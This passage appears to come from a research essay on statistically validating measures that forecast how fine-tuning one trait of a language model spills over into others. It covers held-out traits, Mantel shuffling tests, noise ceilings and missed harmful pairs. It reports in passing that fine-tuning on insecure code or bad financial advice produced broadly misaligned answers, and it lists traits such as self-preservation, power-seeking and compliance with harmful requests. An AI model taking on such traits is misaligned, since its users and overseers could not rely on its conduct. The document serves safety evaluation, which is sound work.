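Reporting raw scores next to the logits would expose this. Testing B on questions where the original model scores near the middle would be better still. Where that isn't possible, training A in the opposite direction can help. If raising A would lower B but B's score is already at the bottom, lowering A may raise B's score.

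### Choose first, then hold out whole traits

Catching these errors one at a time still doesn't show that a measure predicts anything. To show that, researchers have to write the measure down before training starts, including the probe prompts, the layer, the version of the judge and the method for scoring the forecast. Otherwise they can try many versions and keep the one that fits, as *From Data to Behavior* did with its steering strengths. The best of 20 useless measures will, on average, score almost two standard deviations above zero.

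A researcher who fits a forecast to part of the spillover matrix has to test it on the rest, and choosing the test cells at random is a poor way to do it. With 24 traits, there are 552 pairs but only 24 training runs per model, so if the run for spite goes oddly, all 23 of its side effects will be odd. *Strength of Social Tie Predicts Cooperative Investment in a Human Social Network* makes the same point about data on pairs of people, where one unusual person distorts a whole row and column. A forecast fitted to random cells can learn that self-preservation rises after almost any training, then score well by predicting the same rise in the cells held back.

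Holding out whole traits avoids this. Suppose a researcher keeps 6 of the 24 traits out of the fitting:

| Trained trait | Affected trait | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Used in fitting | Used in fitting | 306 |
| Used in fitting | Held out | 108 |
| Held out | Used in fitting | 108 |
| Held out | Held out | 30 |

The last row is the strictest test because neither trait was used in the fitting. Thirty pairs aren't many, so the researcher should repeat the test with different traits held out. The third row is closest to a developer's usual problem, in which the training is new but the worrying traits are familiar.

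### Shuffling the labels

Since the cells aren't independent, the usual formulas for statistical significance make a correlation look more certain than it is. Nathan Mantel introduced a test in 1967 that takes the rows and columns into account. He was looking for clusters of cancer cases in space and time. For traits, the test works like this:

1. Calculate the correlation between the table of distances and the spillover matrix, leaving out the diagonal.
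2. Shuffle the names of the traits in one of the tables. If "spite" takes the place of "honesty", its row and its column both move there.
3. Calculate the correlation again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, and count how often a shuffled table does at least as well as the real one.

If 30 of 9,999 shuffles match the distances at least as well as the original order does, the *p*-value is (30 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or about 0.003. Moving rows and columns together lets each trait keep its own pattern of effects, such as large side effects on everything, and breaks only its match with the distances. The test needs more than a handful of traits. Three traits can be arranged in only six ways, so the *p*-value can't fall below 1/6.

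Zhao and Zhong used this kind of shuffling to test whether transfer was stronger within groups, such as shades of red or cities in one region. They made 100,000 shuffles for each of 30 experimental conditions, and the largest *p*-value was 0.013 after correction for the number of tests. They note that the test is exploratory because they had introduced the color groups for display. They also note that the test can't show whether another training run would give the same matrix.

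A low *p*-value can still mislead if each table has its own internal structure. In *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, Guillot and Rousset (2011) simulated pairs of unrelated quantities that each varied smoothly across a map, as temperature and elevation do. With 50 sites and strong smoothness, a test that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them 25% to 40% of the time. With 200 sites, the rate reached 55%. In a simulation based on real elevations in Cameroon, it was 27.5%.

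Neighboring places have similar temperatures and similar elevations, so the two tables of differences resemble each other even if temperature and elevation are unrelated. Shuffling one table removes the similarity between neighbors, so the shuffled tables match worse than tables from two unrelated maps would.

Some traits, such as spite, narcissism and power-seeking, are also close in meaning. They may have similar side effects for an unrelated reason, such as the style of their training examples. A distance based on meaning could then pass the test without containing any information about particular pairs. One safeguard is to shuffle names only within families of similar traits, so that spite can swap with narcissism but not with honesty. A measure that passes this version of the test can do more than separate harmful traits from kind ones.

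### What the measure adds

Passing a shuffling test shows only that a measure beats chance, and Hunter and colleagues' simpler forecasts do that easily. A new measure should therefore be tested alongside shared drift, which reached 0.58 for SFT, and other models' results, which reached 0.71.

A measure's correlation with spillover doesn't by itself show how much the measure adds to a prediction based on shared drift. Suppose that correlation is 0.40. If the measure is uncorrelated with shared drift, the best weighted combination of the two correlates with spillover at 0.70. If the measure correlates with the drift at 0.5, the combination reaches only 0.59, barely better than the drift alone. The researcher should choose the weights on the traits used for fitting and report the improvement on the held-out traits.

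*Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* describes MRQAP, a version of the shuffling test that checks whether one table predicts another after accounting for further tables. For example, it can test whether related animals associate more than their overlapping ranges would explain. The recommended version shuffles the residuals from regressing a table on the others. For traits, the extra tables could hold the drift and the results of other models. Guillot and Rousset's warning remains relevant, because they found that adjusting for distance on the map removed little of the problem, as the residuals were still smooth.

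Repeating fine-tuning runs shows how well any measure could predict spillover. If two runs that differ only by chance give spillover matrices that correlate at 0.64, the highest correlation a forecast can reach is the square root of that, 0.80. A measure that scores 0.40 is then halfway to the ceiling. Averaging three runs would raise the ceiling to about 0.92. Training 6 of the 24 traits twice more would give a rough estimate of the ceiling and take 12 extra runs per model.

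Repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds shows how much the results vary because of noise in training. Some of the repeats should also use newly written examples, because runs that use the same examples can share the same errors. Shared errors make the runs agree more than they should, so the noise ceiling, which is the best score a measure could get given the noise in the results, looks too high.

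Repeated runs can also show that a result that looks like noise probably isn't. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4o models, fine-tuned on different mixtures of insecure code and chat, what they would wish for. Under the coding prompt, misaligned answers became less common at some point as the share of insecure code increased. With one run per mixture, this drop could have been chance. But they did six runs for each of the key mixtures, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the low point didn't overlap.

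### A good correlation that misses the harmful pair

Developers care more about some errors than others, and a rank correlation treats them all alike. Suppose a developer plans to train a model to be more cooperative and has a forecast for eight other traits. The numbers are invented:

| Affected trait | Forecast | Rank | Spillover | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.9 | 1 | +0.7 | 2 |
| Rule-based ethics | +0.7 | 2 | +0.6 | 3 |
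| Virtue ethics | +0.5 | 3 | +0.4 | 4 |
| Care for animals | +0.4 | 4 | +0.3 | 5 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.1 | 5 | +0.8 | 1 |
| Certainty | 0.0 | 6 | +0.1 | 6 |
| Risk-taking | −0.2 | 7 | −0.1 | 7 |
| Narcissism | −0.4 | 8 | −0.3 | 8 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 20, so ρ is 1 − 120/504, or 0.76. That would be higher than the ρ of any forecast of SFT spillover that Hunter and colleagues tested. Seven of the eight predictions are within 0.2 of the true value. The eighth is for the only trait whose actual change would have made the developer reconsider. If the developer investigates only harmful traits with a forecast above 0.3, they will investigate none and miss the one harmful side effect.

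The problem gets worse as the table grows. Take a forecast that puts *n* pairs in perfect order, except that it places the largest side effect last. Its rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6/(*n* + 1)

For 20 pairs, that is 0.71. For all 552 pairs, it is 0.99.

A validation study should therefore also count how many harmful changes the forecast catches and how many false alarms it raises. Before training, the researcher lists the traits that would be harmful and sets how large a rise counts and what forecast will trigger an alarm. Alarms depend on the size of the forecast, which rank correlation ignores. In Hunter and colleagues' experiment, where the forecast from human psychology predicted larger effects, the measured effect was typically only 0.63 times the predicted one, so a fixed alarm level could have produced many false alarms.

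Harmful side effects are rare, so counts of how many a measure catches are uncertain. A measure that catches all 10 in a test could still miss about a quarter of such effects in the long run.

False alarms can also leave a developer with almost as many training runs as before. Suppose 28 of 552 pairs are harmful, and a measure flags 80% of them along with 10% of the rest. That makes about 22 correct alarms and 52 false ones. One training run on trait A checks every alarm about the effects of training A, but 74 alarms spread over 24 traits would leave few traits without one. A developer who checked every alarm would therefore train nearly every trait. The same measure could still help someone planning a single training run decide which tests to write.

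### Changing the distance on purpose

Even a measure that passes all these tests may only correlate with whatever makes the traits change together. Zhao and Zhong call for targeted interventions to settle this for their own measures. Zhao, Wu and colleagues' experiments on the distance between system prompts show what such a test can look like.

To test whether the distance between traits A and B affects how much fine-tuning on A changes B, a researcher could make two copies of a model. The researcher would train the first copy to bring A and B closer together according to the measure, and give the second the same amount of training, meant to leave the distance unchanged. The researcher would then fine-tune both copies on A and score B. If the distance has an effect, B should change more in the first copy. The second copy is essential because extra training alone can alter how much B changes.

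How the researcher shortens the distance matters too. The owl recipe is unsuitable because it teaches the model to show B whenever it shows A, so more spillover would not be evidence about the distance. A fairer method would change something the measure responds to without teaching the model to link A and B. For example, the researcher could train the model to give replies of the same length when prompted for A and for B. If the output divergence falls but the spillover stays the same, the measure was responding to length.

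The experiment can also start from a known change in spillover and check whether the measure detects it. After the five rounds of editing, training on bad financial advice produced about half as much broad misalignment as before, though the model gave bad financial advice just as often. A measure that tracks the link between the two traits should put them farther apart in the edited model, even before that training. Both versions of the model are small, so this test would take less compute than most.
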